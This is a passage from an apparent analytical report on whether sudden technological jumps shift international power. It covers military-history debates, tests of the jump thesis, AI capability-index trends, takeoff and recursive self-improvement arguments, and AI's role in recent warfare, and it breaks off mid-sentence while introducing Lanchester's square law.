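Daryl Press doubted Biddle's claim that the coalition needed both superior skill and superior technology to win with so few losses. Biddle's own evidence partly supports this doubt, because the US Marines fought mainly with 1960s tanks that lacked thermal sights and lost fewer tanks than the Army. Biddle uses the Marines to show that ground technology alone can't explain the low losses, but their record also makes it harder to show that the technology was needed at all. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts thought Biddle gave too little weight to the bombing, which could have damaged the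 Iraqis' ability to fight even where it left their tanks intact. Biddle defended his explanation in the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997).

The simulation cannot settle the dispute, because its results depend on what its designers assumed about how well crews see, shoot and react. It also started from one unusually well-documented battle in open desert.

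### A century of continuity?

In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle extended the argument to land warfare since 1900. He thinks that how an army uses its forces, which he calls *force employment*, explains more than the number or quality of its weapons. By 1918 the armies on the Western Front had developed what he calls the *modern system*. Soldiers spread out, used cover, and moved in small groups while others fired to keep the enemy down. Defenders kept troops in depth and held back reserves. An army that does this well offers few easy targets, so better enemy weapons hurt it much less than they hurt an army in the open.

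One of his case studies is the German offensive of March 1918, which broke through the British lines although weapons were much the same as in the years of deadlock. In another, the British attacked in Normandy in July 1944 with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans, but a deep German defence stopped them. Predictions based on equipment would have been wrong in both battles.

He also ran statistical tests on twentieth-century wars and battles. Population, economic output and the size of the armed forces predicted the winner only a little better than a coin toss. A technological advantage, which Biddle measured by the average date each side's main weapons had entered service, was only weakly related to success. His theory also predicts that results should become more varied as weapons improve, since skilled armies stay fairly safe while unskilled ones suffer more, and he found some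 evidence of this. So gradual improvement in weapons can shift power relations even when methods stay the same, because it widens the gap between armies that have mastered the modern system and armies that haven't.

Because the existing data did not record force employment, these tests could show that rival explanations were weak but not directly that Biddle's was strong. Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz later assessed how armies had fought and reported in 2012 that the modern system helped to predict victory. The average age of a side's weapons is also a crude measure, since it would miss the benefit of connecting old weapons to a new network, the main gain that Ogarkov and Marshall expected.

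Lawrence Freedman objected that Biddle had a theory of battle and not of war. A state can win most of its battles and still lose the war because it runs out of money, allies or public support. This objection also limits how much the coin-toss result counts against the gradualists, because many wars since 1900 were too short or too limited for economic strength to have its full effect.

Biddle and Krepinevich agree that equipment achieves little without suitable methods, but they disagree about whether long-range precision weapons will eventually make the old methods useless. Before American forces attacked al-Qaeda fighters in Afghanistan's Shah-i-Kot valley in March 2002, aircraft and other sensors searched an area of about ten kilometres by ten. Biddle found that the search had detected fewer than half of the enemy positions before troops ran into them.

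## How the claim can be tested

Krepinevich's list of military revolutions leaves out the failures, and writing about technology and power often has the same fault. Suppose twenty technologies improved suddenly, two hundred improved gradually, and 30% of each group shifted power between states. Suddenness would then make no difference. But a historian who studied only the six sudden improvements that shifted power would see no counterexamples and could wrongly conclude that suddenness mattered.

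Writers can also choose a metric after they know the outcome. Many people credit Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 with transforming the American cotton industry, and some think it helped cause the Civil War. Grace reports that the gin was probably a moderate jump in how much cotton one worker could clean in a day, though the data are poor and two obscure earlier gins look like bigger jumps. Total American cotton production seems to have grown just as fast before Whitney's gin as after it, so whether the gin counts as a sudden jump depends on the metric.

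Researchers have just as much freedom in choosing dates. Krepinevich notes in The National Interest that Roger Bacon's recipe for gunpowder dates from 1267, that cannon appeared in significant numbers about sixty years later, and that they began to force many besieged cities to surrender only in the 1420s. Gunpowder took more than 150 years to change siege warfare if the researcher counts from the recipe, but a few decades if the count starts with the longer barrels and better powder of the fifteenth century. In a fair test, the researcher applies the same dating rule, such as counting from the first use in war, to every case.

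Finally, the effects of a technology are easily confused with those of wealth or organisation. Artillery was expensive, so it mainly helped rulers who were already richer than their rivals. They used it to subdue poorer neighbours and rebellious nobles, then spent the extra revenue on more artillery. The United States could spend about $23 billion in 2018 prices on the first nuclear weapons because it had the world's largest economy, and it would have been the strongest state in 1945 even without them.

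### When power comes first

A harder problem is that changes in power can affect technology. Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt new technology faster when power is spread more evenly among states. Most new technologies threaten somebody's business, and those who stand to lose press their government to block the technology. A government has more reason to resist this pressure when it fears falling behind its rivals.

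In the model, a possible rival's strength is equally likely to lie anywhere between −γ and γ, so γ measures how unequal states are. Two states in a dispute both stand firm only if their strengths differ by less than some amount Δ. Otherwise the weaker one backs down. For a country near the middle of the range, the share of possible rivals within Δ of its own strength is Δ/γ. If γ halves, that share doubles, and a little extra strength is more likely to decide a dispute.

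Milner and Solstad tested the idea using data on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They added about 16,000 observations to an existing data set and calculated how fast the use of each technology per person grew in each country. They stopped counting a technology once its leading user began to abandon it, so that a country sending fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived would not appear technologically backward.

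To measure how unequal states were, they used

concentration = √[(Σ*s*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)],

where *s* is each state's share of world power and *n* is the number of states. The score is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. Four states with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent would score about 0.26. The actual score ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

When concentration fell from 0.28 to 0.24, technology use grew by about 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.3 per cent. In a *Granger test*, which checks whether past changes in one series help to predict another, past concentration helped to predict adoption, but the reverse was not true.

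Their historical example is Sweden, where parliament had for more than 25 years rejected state funding for railways, and private schemes had failed. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, parliament agreed to large public investment. Johan August Gripenstedt, later finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Speakers in the debate treated the military value of railways as obvious, so the decision did not depend on a new discovery about what trains could do.

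The statistical evidence is weaker than it first appears. The main test uses more than 80,000 observations, but concentration has only one value a year, the same for every country, so the data contain fewer than two hundred different values of the variable that matters most. When Milner and Solstad analysed yearly world averages and allowed for the spread of democracy, the estimated effect fell by about a third but remained statistically significant. The effect also held when they removed steel and energy from the measure of power, which makes it less likely that the two variables being compared were measuring the same thing.

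Their result is a reason not to conclude that railways caused a shift in power just because it happened as they spread. This applies less to the invention of technologies than to their adoption, because they found no link between concentration and the pace of invention for these twenty technologies. The Granger tests also provide little evidence about whether technology changes power in the long run, because they used lags of at most four years, while the effects of railways on armies took decades.

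Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, likewise argues that technology and world politics affect each other. He adds that new technology redistributes wealth, creates winners and losers, and changes what people want. A new technology could therefore change a state's aims without changing its strength, and a test that measured only strength would miss this.

### Using a date that nobody chose

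One way to avoid reverse causation is to use a *natural experiment*, in which something outside the participants' control determines when or where a technology arrives. Steinwender's study of the 1866 cable is an example. It could use daily cotton prices, but political power seldom has even a good yearly measure. If the political effects take decades, many other things will also have changed by then.

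Comparing politics before and after a sharp date also measures the effect of getting a technology, not the effect of getting it suddenly. To isolate suddenness, a researcher could compare colonies that went straight from slow ships to a telegraph with colonies that first got faster steamers and railways. If sudden jumps matter more, officials in the first group should have lost more of their independence, even once messages reached both groups equally fast. This comparison could mislead too, because governments chose where to support new cables. Accidental cable breaks might provide a better test, because nobody chose when they happened.

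### Breaks in national power

Another approach is to look for sudden changes in a long record of state power. The usual record is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which Milner and Solstad also used. It averages a state's shares of the world's population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, and iron and steel production. The index is part of Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, which covers 1816 to 2022.

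A *structural-break test* treats each year as a possible dividing line and fits one trend before it and another after it. Some year will always fit best, so the test then compares that split with what chance would produce. If the jump thesis is right, a break should appear soon after one state makes a large jump that its rivals can't copy. Gradualists would expect trends to diverge slowly, with sharp breaks mainly after major wars.

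CINC is poorly suited to this. It counts nuclear weapons only through military spending and personnel, so the largest jump on AI Impacts' list could barely affect the scores. The concentration score also misses cases where two states swap places, because it stays the same when they do. Errors in the data can also look like real changes in power. In one version, a typing error gave Russia about 15 million military personnel in 2000 instead of about one million. When Correlates of War corrected it, Russia's score for that year fell from 0.11 to 0.05.

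*Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) applied this kind of test to deaths in battle and found changes around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994. The change around 1950 came soon after both the first nuclear weapons and the end of the Second World War, so its timing alone does not show that nuclear weapons caused it.

Three of the four dates fall within ten years of a large jump on AI Impacts' list, but chance alone would produce two or three such matches. The list has so many events after 1850 that about 57 per cent of all years between 1816 and 2007 are that close to one. Two of the matches are also implausible. The jump nearest to 1910 is the Paris Gun, which came eight years later, and the one nearest to 1994 is a superconductor.

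Researchers also disagree about whether the pattern of war changed after the Second World War. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) describes a test that keeps the starting dates of 95 wars and draws the size of each war at random from the historical record. The test measures how often these simulated histories contain a period as calm as 1940 to 2003, which had five large wars, or one every 12.8 years. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) cites work by Clauset and by Cirillo and Taleb that found no statistical evidence of a lasting decline in war. Because very large wars are so rare, several calm decades can occur by chance.

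### Fast and slow improvements of the same size

The most direct test of the claim is to compare real cases of sudden and gradual advances of the same size. Transatlantic liners and aeroplanes made similar gains in speed, but they cannot be used to test the effect of suddenness because their capacities differed enormously. Liners took a century to become about four times faster, and Alcock and Brown's flight of 1919 was a sudden gain of the same size. Their aeroplane carried two men and some mail, while the liner *Queen Mary* could carry some 15,000 soldiers during the Second World War.

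Pairs also have to match in who had the technology and for how long. The researcher should start counting political effects when the gradual improvement begins, because a slow advance may shift power before it reaches its final level. Counting only from the end would leave out any earlier effects and bias the comparison in favour of the jump.

A small number of good pairs would be enough to detect a strong effect. If suddenness made no difference, there would be a 1 in 32 chance that the jump had the larger political effect in all of five pairs, and about a 1 per cent chance that it did in at least nine of ten. It would help if the people judging the political effects didn't know which improvements counted as jumps, though that is hard to arrange with something as famous as the atomic bomb.

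Such a study could produce clear evidence against either side. The jump thesis would be weaker if gradual improvements shifted power as much as sudden ones, or if states that had a large military jump to themselves usually gained little. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is already a difficult case for that thesis. Evidence that jumps caused larger changes, and that these lasted at least thirty years, would count against the gradualists, especially if the winner had a smaller economy and was slower to spread the technology. A quick victory that a richer coalition later reversed would not count against them.

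### Forecasts written in advance

Forecasters can't choose their cases after seeing the result, but they can make a forecast too vague to fail. The Living Library's *technological innovations and future shifts in international politics* reproduces a prediction that 2013 to 2020 would bring important innovations and "massive geopolitical shifts" in many regions, a description that would fit almost any eight years in modern history.

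Krepinevich made more specific predictions in 1994. He expected armed forces to become much better at finding and precisely hitting large numbers of targets over a wide area, which has broadly happened. But he gave no figures, and said the change might take several decades or arrive within ten or fifteen years. He also warned that the United States might soon face a serious military competitor. China's rise either confirmed this warning or came too late to do so, depending on what "soon" and "serious" mean.

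A useful forecast needs a probability, a date and an outcome that both sides can recognise. Suppose a state is about to get a weapon that its rivals will lack for five years. A believer in jumps gives a 70 per cent chance that it will win a named territorial concession in that time, and a gradualist gives 20 per cent. A standard score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. If the state wins the concession, the believer scores 0.09 and the gradualist 0.64. If it doesn't, they score 0.49 and 0.04. One result could be luck, so they would need many such forecasts, and states don't often get weapons like that.

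### Two lists compared

The claim can be roughly tested now by comparing AI Impacts' ten largest jumps with Krepinevich's ten revolutions. The comparison and the judgements in both tables are this report's own. An event "changed power relations" if, within fifty years, the device or its close successors altered what one state could make another do.

| Large jump | Changed power relations? | Reason |
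|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | No | It displayed power that Egypt's ruler already had |
| *Great Eastern* | No | It lost money as a liner, though it later laid the 1866 cable |
| Atlantic cable, 1858 | No | It failed within weeks |
| Atlantic cable, 1866 | Yes, slowly | It began a lasting network that Britain used against Germany in 1914 |
| Paris Gun | No | It was too inaccurate and fired small shells |
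| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Doubtful | Intercontinental bombers mattered only after decades of further progress |
| George Washington Bridge | No | It carried local traffic |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | They made great powers much more reluctant to fight one another |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Yes | Its successors made the United States vulnerable within about ten years |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconductor | No | It had no clear effect on relations between states |

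Only three of the ten jumps clearly changed power relations, and the cable would not count among them if the limit were thirty years instead of fifty. A large jump is evidently not enough. The three that did are all among the five largest, which would happen by chance one time in twelve if size made no difference. This is slight evidence that bigger jumps matter more, but it may have as much to do with what the devices were for, since governments could use all three against their rivals and could not use a bridge that way.

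The second table starts from changes that Krepinevich already considers important and looks for large jumps in the technology behind them.

| Revolution | Large measured jump? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry | Unmeasured | AI Impacts did not study bows or pikes |
| Artillery | Unmeasured | Explosives gained power slowly, but there is no similar record for cannon |
| Sail and shot | Unmeasured | There is no record of ships' firepower |
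| Fortress | Unmeasured | There is no record of how well walls resisted cannon |
| Gunpowder | Unmeasured | Hoffman's estimates of French firing rates begin only in 1600 |
| Napoleonic | Unmeasured | Much of the change was in organisation |
| Land warfare | Doubtful | The Atlantic cables were jumps, but armies used telegraphs on land |
| Naval | Doubtful | The *Great Eastern* was a jump, but it was a civilian ship |
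| Interwar | Doubtful | The 1919 flight was a jump, but aircraft speed rose without one |
| Nuclear | Yes | Both the bomb and the missile were jumps |

Nuclear weapons are the only clear match between a technological jump and a military revolution. The doubtful cases each have a jump nearby that had little to do with the revolution. The American Civil War, for instance, is Krepinevich's first example of the revolution in land warfare. The nearby jump was in transatlantic telegraphy, but the whole war took place after the 1858 cable failed and before the next one succeeded. Grace also found other guns of the period that fired about as fast as breech-loading rifles, which counts against treating those rifles as the jump.

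This is a very weak test. Six of the ten revolutions have no usable measurements, and the doubtful ones involved technologies, such as radar and overland telegraphs, that AI Impacts did not check for jumps. The number of revolutions with a large jump could be anything from one to ten. The lists also leave out technologies that improved gradually without shifting power, so they can't show whether a jump makes a power shift more likely.

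Artillery may be the easiest gap to fill. Krepinevich says cheaper iron cut the cost of a cannon by about a third in the fifteenth century, and Hoffman has already used gun prices to measure progress in later periods. A price series going back to the 1320s, along with records of how long sieges lasted, could show whether cannon improved suddenly before castles began to fall.

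## Is progress in AI a jump or a steep slope?

AI researchers have many more measurements than historians of early cannon do, but the useful ones cover only a few years. The research group Epoch AI combines models' scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

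### Two steps on Epoch AI's index

OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023. The record reached 130.0 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fifteen months later, so progress was running at about 3 points a year. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. o1-mini scored 136.6, twelve weeks (0.23 years) after the last record. By AI Impacts' method, the jump was

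(136.6 − 130.0) / 3.0 − 0.23 = about 2 years.

The better-known o1-preview scored 135.8, which gives about 1.7 years.

The earlier rate is the weak point in this calculation. GPT-4 was unusually good for its date and kept the record for almost a year, so a line that starts there is very flat. Epoch AI fits a line to all the non-reasoning models that set records up to February 2025, and that line rises by about 6 points a year. Its line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points higher, which equals about nine months of progress at that rate. By either estimate, the step is far smaller than the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires before it reports a jump. To be ten years ahead of the 3-point trend, a model released in September 2024 would have needed about 161 points, and no model scored that high until April 2026.

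The latest big step was smaller still. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Epoch AI first gave Astra 167 points, but Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts it at 166. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the jump was

(166 − 162.5) / 14 − 0.24 = about 0.01 years,

or a few days. The original score would make it about a month.

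These scores come from different editions of the index, so small differences between them mean little. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in the statistics behind the index. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026), published the following week, points out that the results depend on how the new version treats perfect scores. Epoch AI's own forecast, based on data up to 1 September, is a safer check. It gave a 90 per cent chance that the next record-setting model, if released on 3 September, would score between 162.0 and 170.8. Both of Astra's scores are well inside that range.

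No company clearly pulled away from the others later in the year, either. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead on a rival index in November with 65 points. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the leading models tied at 62 when Fable ran at less than its maximum effort.

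### Faster growth since 2024

The rate of AI progress changed sharply. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI progress, fitting each curve to early results and checking how well it predicted later ones. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Grace found the same combination of a jump and faster growth in many older technologies, although the jump in AI was small.

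Epoch AI could not determine the shape of the curve, because several steepening curves fitted almost as well. It also found no acceleration on the fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. The three measures on which progress sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress in tasks such as diplomacy or military planning may have sped up much less.

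Between June 2024 and June 2026 the record rose by 32.5 points, which would have taken nearly eleven years at 3 points a year. The rise came in thirteen successive records, none of which was worth even ten years of progress. AI Impacts' method also adjusts quickly to faster growth, because it generally starts a new trend at the third data point. After two surprising advances in a row, its researchers expect the faster pace to continue and stop counting it as surprising.

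Steady growth in resources can account for a slope this steep. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses data in which a tenfold increase in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, adds about 15 points to the index. It cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. Together these are equivalent to a 12- to 15-fold increase in compute each year, which would add 16 to 18 points, slightly more than Epoch AI observes. But both were also growing before 2024, when progress was slower, so they don't explain why it sped up.

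### Sudden results from smooth progress

Progress on single benchmarks looks much more sudden. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5 per cent when the test launched in March 2026 and 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September, under comparable conditions. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day when it used software features that OpenAI had designed, so the tools around a model can matter as much as a new model.

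AI Impacts' method can't put the rise in years of progress, because it needs at least two earlier points to establish a trend and the benchmark was new. The statistical model that Epoch AI uses for its mathematics index suggests another way to look at it. The model gives the chance of a correct answer as

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* set to 1, a model three units below the difficulty gets 5 per cent of such questions right, one level with it gets 50 per cent, and one three units above gets 95 per cent. Steady gains in ability therefore produce a score that stays near zero, climbs quickly and then levels off.

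ARC-AGI-3 roughly fits this pattern. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, between the other two results. By this formula, the record ability rose by about one unit a month, both from March to July and from July to September. Three scores are too few to prove anything, but a sudden leap in ability isn't needed to explain them.

Cyber attacks may have a similar threshold. Suppose an attack needs twenty successful steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes about 1 per cent of attacks. At 95 per cent it completes 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent, 82 per cent. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that two models released that year did better on cyber tasks than its earlier trends predicted.

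Observers disagreed about whether one 2026 model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was off trend in general. Epoch AI's table has no score for it. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic tracked it with its own version of the index, which included internal benchmarks, so outsiders can't fully check the result. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Its estimate for Mythos was "at least 16 hours". A month or two earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had managed about 12 hours. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, the trend would have reached 14 to 17 hours by the time of Mythos. Mythos could have been on trend, but METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours, so it could also have been far ahead.

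The effects of Mythos were easier to see. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported in July that disclosures of software vulnerabilities had spiked after Mythos, while the publicly available models on Epoch AI's index stayed close to the trend line. The spike fits the threshold thesis, but more disclosures need not mean more damage, since defenders can use them to fix their software. The October issue, by Stewart (2026), links to Epoch AI data in which cyber incidents stayed flat after Claude Fable 5 came out.

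### Ten years is a strange yardstick for AI

A ten-year jump is harder to achieve in a fast-moving field, and AI is an extreme case. The length of task that AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, ten years of progress is thirty doublings, or a billionfold increase. On Epoch AI's index, a ten-year jump would mean gaining 140 points at once, three and a half times the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra.

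For politics, it may be more useful to compare the rate of progress with the time institutions need to respond, which was decades for both Swedish railways and American aircraft carriers. If a government needs five years to pass a law and train the people who enforce it, then on the present trend models would be 70 points better by the time it finished, nearly twice the difference between GPT-4 and Astra.

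Cunningham and colleagues think rapid progress could outpace regulators, courts and democratic procedures, and that political elites might use a temporary gain in power to capture institutions. They also expect adjustment costs to rise with speed, as some economists argue they did when Chinese imports displaced American workers. A steep slope could have all these effects without a break in the trend. It could also cause Powell's commitment problem if AI shifted military power as fast as it improves on benchmarks.

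A gradualist would answer that people can see change coming when progress follows a slope. Anyone who followed Epoch AI's index from late 2024 could have forecast Astra's score to within a few points. But the vulnerability disclosures suggest that people can't tell from a forecast score which new uses will become practical.

### The argument about takeoff

The most important possible jump in AI is still in the future. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed every human in intelligence could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Recursive self-improvement* (2008), comparing it to a nuclear reactor. The reaction dies away if each splitting atom causes on average slightly less than one other to split, but grows if it causes slightly more than one. Similarly, a small improvement could take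 AI past a critical point, after which it might quickly become far more capable than people.

Paul Christiano disagreed in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms research, somebody will build one that is slightly worse but still very useful, and competing companies will already have taken the easy gains. He expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would be extraordinary, since doubling in four years means growth of 19 per cent a year.

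Progress up to late 2026 seems to fit Christiano's account better, because AI has improved through many useful intermediate models. This record doesn't settle the argument, which is mainly about what happens once AI can do most AI research itself.

### Does AI research feed on itself?

Cunningham and colleagues turn Yudkowsky's critical point into something that companies could measure. They call progress a *self-sustaining acceleration* if AI capabilities would keep improving faster and faster with no growth in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. In their simplest usable version, this happens when

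*r* × *e* × *s* > 1.

Here *r* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1. The term *e* is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's index, and *s* is the number of points gained per unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency, about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if *e* is at least 1/6.5, which means that each extra point raises research effort by at least about 15 per cent.

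Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent. Anthropic's staff reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive by the time of Mythos Preview. Claude had improved by about 16 points since February 2025, when there was no clear productivity gain, so the fourfold gain works out to about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger.

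That conclusion depends heavily on two uncertain numbers. The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it is the staff's own impression, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But one 2026 estimate has algorithmic efficiency rising tenfold a year instead of threefold. The table shows the strength of the loop in each case, where 1 is the critical value.

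| Gain in researchers' productivity | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Fourfold | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The only case above 1 combines the two most favourable numbers. It also assumes that research effort was only tripling. Faster growth in effort would lower *r*, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months of 2026. But an average can hide a recent change. If the first 8 of those 16 points had added nothing and the last 8 had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent return would be about 19 per cent a point, already above the threshold.

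Passing the threshold would not guarantee an explosion, because the loop could weaken again. Researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, and experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. AI may speed up only part of the work. If two processes each account for half the cost of training, making one free only doubles overall efficiency. Progress would then come in a spurt and stall until AI could improve the other process too. If the loop mostly improves abilities that are easy to check, such as programming, AI research could accelerate while most of the economy doesn't.

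*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that we can't tell how fast growth will be just from the fact that feedback exists. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also considers the delay before a better model makes research more productive. If training, testing and deploying a model takes six months, even a strong feedback loop can complete only two cycles a year.

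Forecasts vary widely, partly because they concern different events. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, was 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028.

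Even if the index rose three times as fast, by 42 points a year instead of 14, the change would be hard to see as a jump. If new records kept arriving about every two months, as they did from 2024 to 2026, each would add about 7 points. The first would be only four months ahead of the old trend.

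## AI in warfare: does machine speed amount to a revolution?

Benchmark scores don't measure what an army can do with a model. To assess that, Owen Daniels (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), checked AI against Krepinevich's four elements of a military revolution. He concluded in *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"* that AI was unlikely to transform warfare in the near term. ChatGPT was three weeks old at the time, so his assessment needs updating.

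### The four elements

The first element is technological change. Daniels found that progress was fast but uneven, because systems often failed outside the conditions they were trained for or when an enemy tried to deceive them. Models have since improved greatly, and armies use them in war. Maven, the Pentagon's main AI programme, began in 2017 as software for picking out objects in drone video. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), it now combines satellite images with intelligence on troops and suggests how to attack a target. Officers can question it in ordinary language, and they did so through Anthropic's model Claude when the United States went to war with Iran in 2026.

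New technology then has to become working military systems. In 2022 the American projects to link sensors with weapons, and to fly robot aircraft alongside crewed ones, were at an early stage. By 2026 Maven was in use in a large war, and Russia and Ukraine were building millions of small drones a year. Most of these drones were not autonomous, at least in 2024. Paul Scharre, who visited Ukraine that year, reports in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that human pilots flew most of them remotely and lost control of them if the communications link failed. Some newer drones can lock on to a target and finish the attack without a pilot.

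Operational innovation, the third element, means a new way of fighting. Daniels found that American and Chinese plans used AI to improve existing methods. Ukraine has since gone further. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that his forces had captured a Russian position using only ground robots and drones, for the first time in the war. According to Portal Obronny's *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń* (2026), he also said that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months. One captured position is weak evidence of a new way of fighting, but 22,000 missions suggest that Ukraine now uses ground robots routinely.

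Daniels found no organisational adaptation in either the American or the Chinese armed forces. But Ukraine created a separate force for unmanned systems in 2024, and Russia followed in November 2025. Portal Obronny cites the Ukrainian commander-in-chief's claim that Russia planned to expand its force from 101,000 to 165,500 troops by the end of 2026. The United States has found it harder to change. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists eight obstacles, including cultural inertia, bureaucracy and the difficulty of making new systems work with old ones.

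In the two armies that have reorganised most, therefore, humans pilot most of the drones. The United States has some of the most advanced AI, but has mainly used it to speed up a familiar kind of air campaign. This fits Daniels's longer paper, *The "AI RMA"*, which suggests that AI is more likely to complete the reconnaissance-strike revolution that Soviet officers described than to start a new one. The publisher's description of his new book, *AI and the Future of War* (2026), still says that AI "is not yet revolutionizing warfare".

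AI may not bring one clear turning point in warfare. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz compares AI with electricity and the combustion engine rather than with a particular weapon. The engine led to tanks, aircraft and supply lorries at different times, and AI could likewise change different parts of war years apart.

### RAND's four competitions

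In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a study for the American research institute RAND Corporation, Burdette and six colleagues (2026) instead assume that human brainpower no longer limits what armed forces can do. This lets them ask what would still limit an army, without forecasting when AI will get that far. They examine four contests that run through most wars. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* summarises the results.

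They think AI favours quantity over quality. Western air forces have long bought small numbers of excellent aircraft, partly because every aircraft needs a trained pilot. Robot aircraft need no pilot, ejection seat or life support, and an air force could store them for years like missiles. China's crewed J-20 costs an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robot fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 would.

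They expect hiders to do better against finders than many people assume. AI helps the finder analyse data faster, but it can also help the hider coordinate decoys, send false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. Suppose an army hides 10 real missile launchers among 990 decoys. If the enemy's software recognises 95 per cent of the real launchers and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of the decoys, it will flag about 9 launchers and 50 decoys. About five in every six weapons fired at flagged targets would be wasted on decoys.

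The RAND researchers also point out that combining reports from many sensors is *NP-hard*, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. This is a weak reason to expect hiding to work, because computers often find good answers to such problems in practice. Their better argument is that even a superintelligent machine can't analyse information it doesn't have. If the researchers are right, Lieber and Press's fear that mobile missiles are becoming easy to find may be exaggerated, at least for states that can afford plenty of decoys.

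The third contest is between central and delegated command. Burdette and colleagues expect armies to keep *mission command*, in which senior officers set the aim and local ones decide how to achieve it, rather than let a machine at headquarters direct everything or swarms of drones run themselves. Their reason is that headquarters and front-line units each know things the other doesn't, however capable their machines are. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* similarly argues that AI can help junior leaders act on their own by sending them only the information they need.

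In cyber conflict, they think AI could eventually help the defender more. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to protect everything. If AI writes code with far fewer flaws, attackers will have less to exploit, although the defender's own AI systems then become targets. The shift toward defense may take a long time, since governments and companies will keep using old software for years, and models are already good at finding its flaws.

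The researchers advise the American military to use AI for mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. Only mass is mainly about equipment, and none of the four depends on deciding faster than the enemy. The researchers also consider the organisational challenge as great as the technical one, much as Krepinevich would.

### Lanchester's square law

The argument for quantity relies on a model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published around the start of the First World War. Suppose *A* aircraft fight *B* enemy aircraft, and each can fire at any opponent. If every aircraft on the first side destroys *a* enemies an hour, and every aircraft on the second destroys *b*, the losses are

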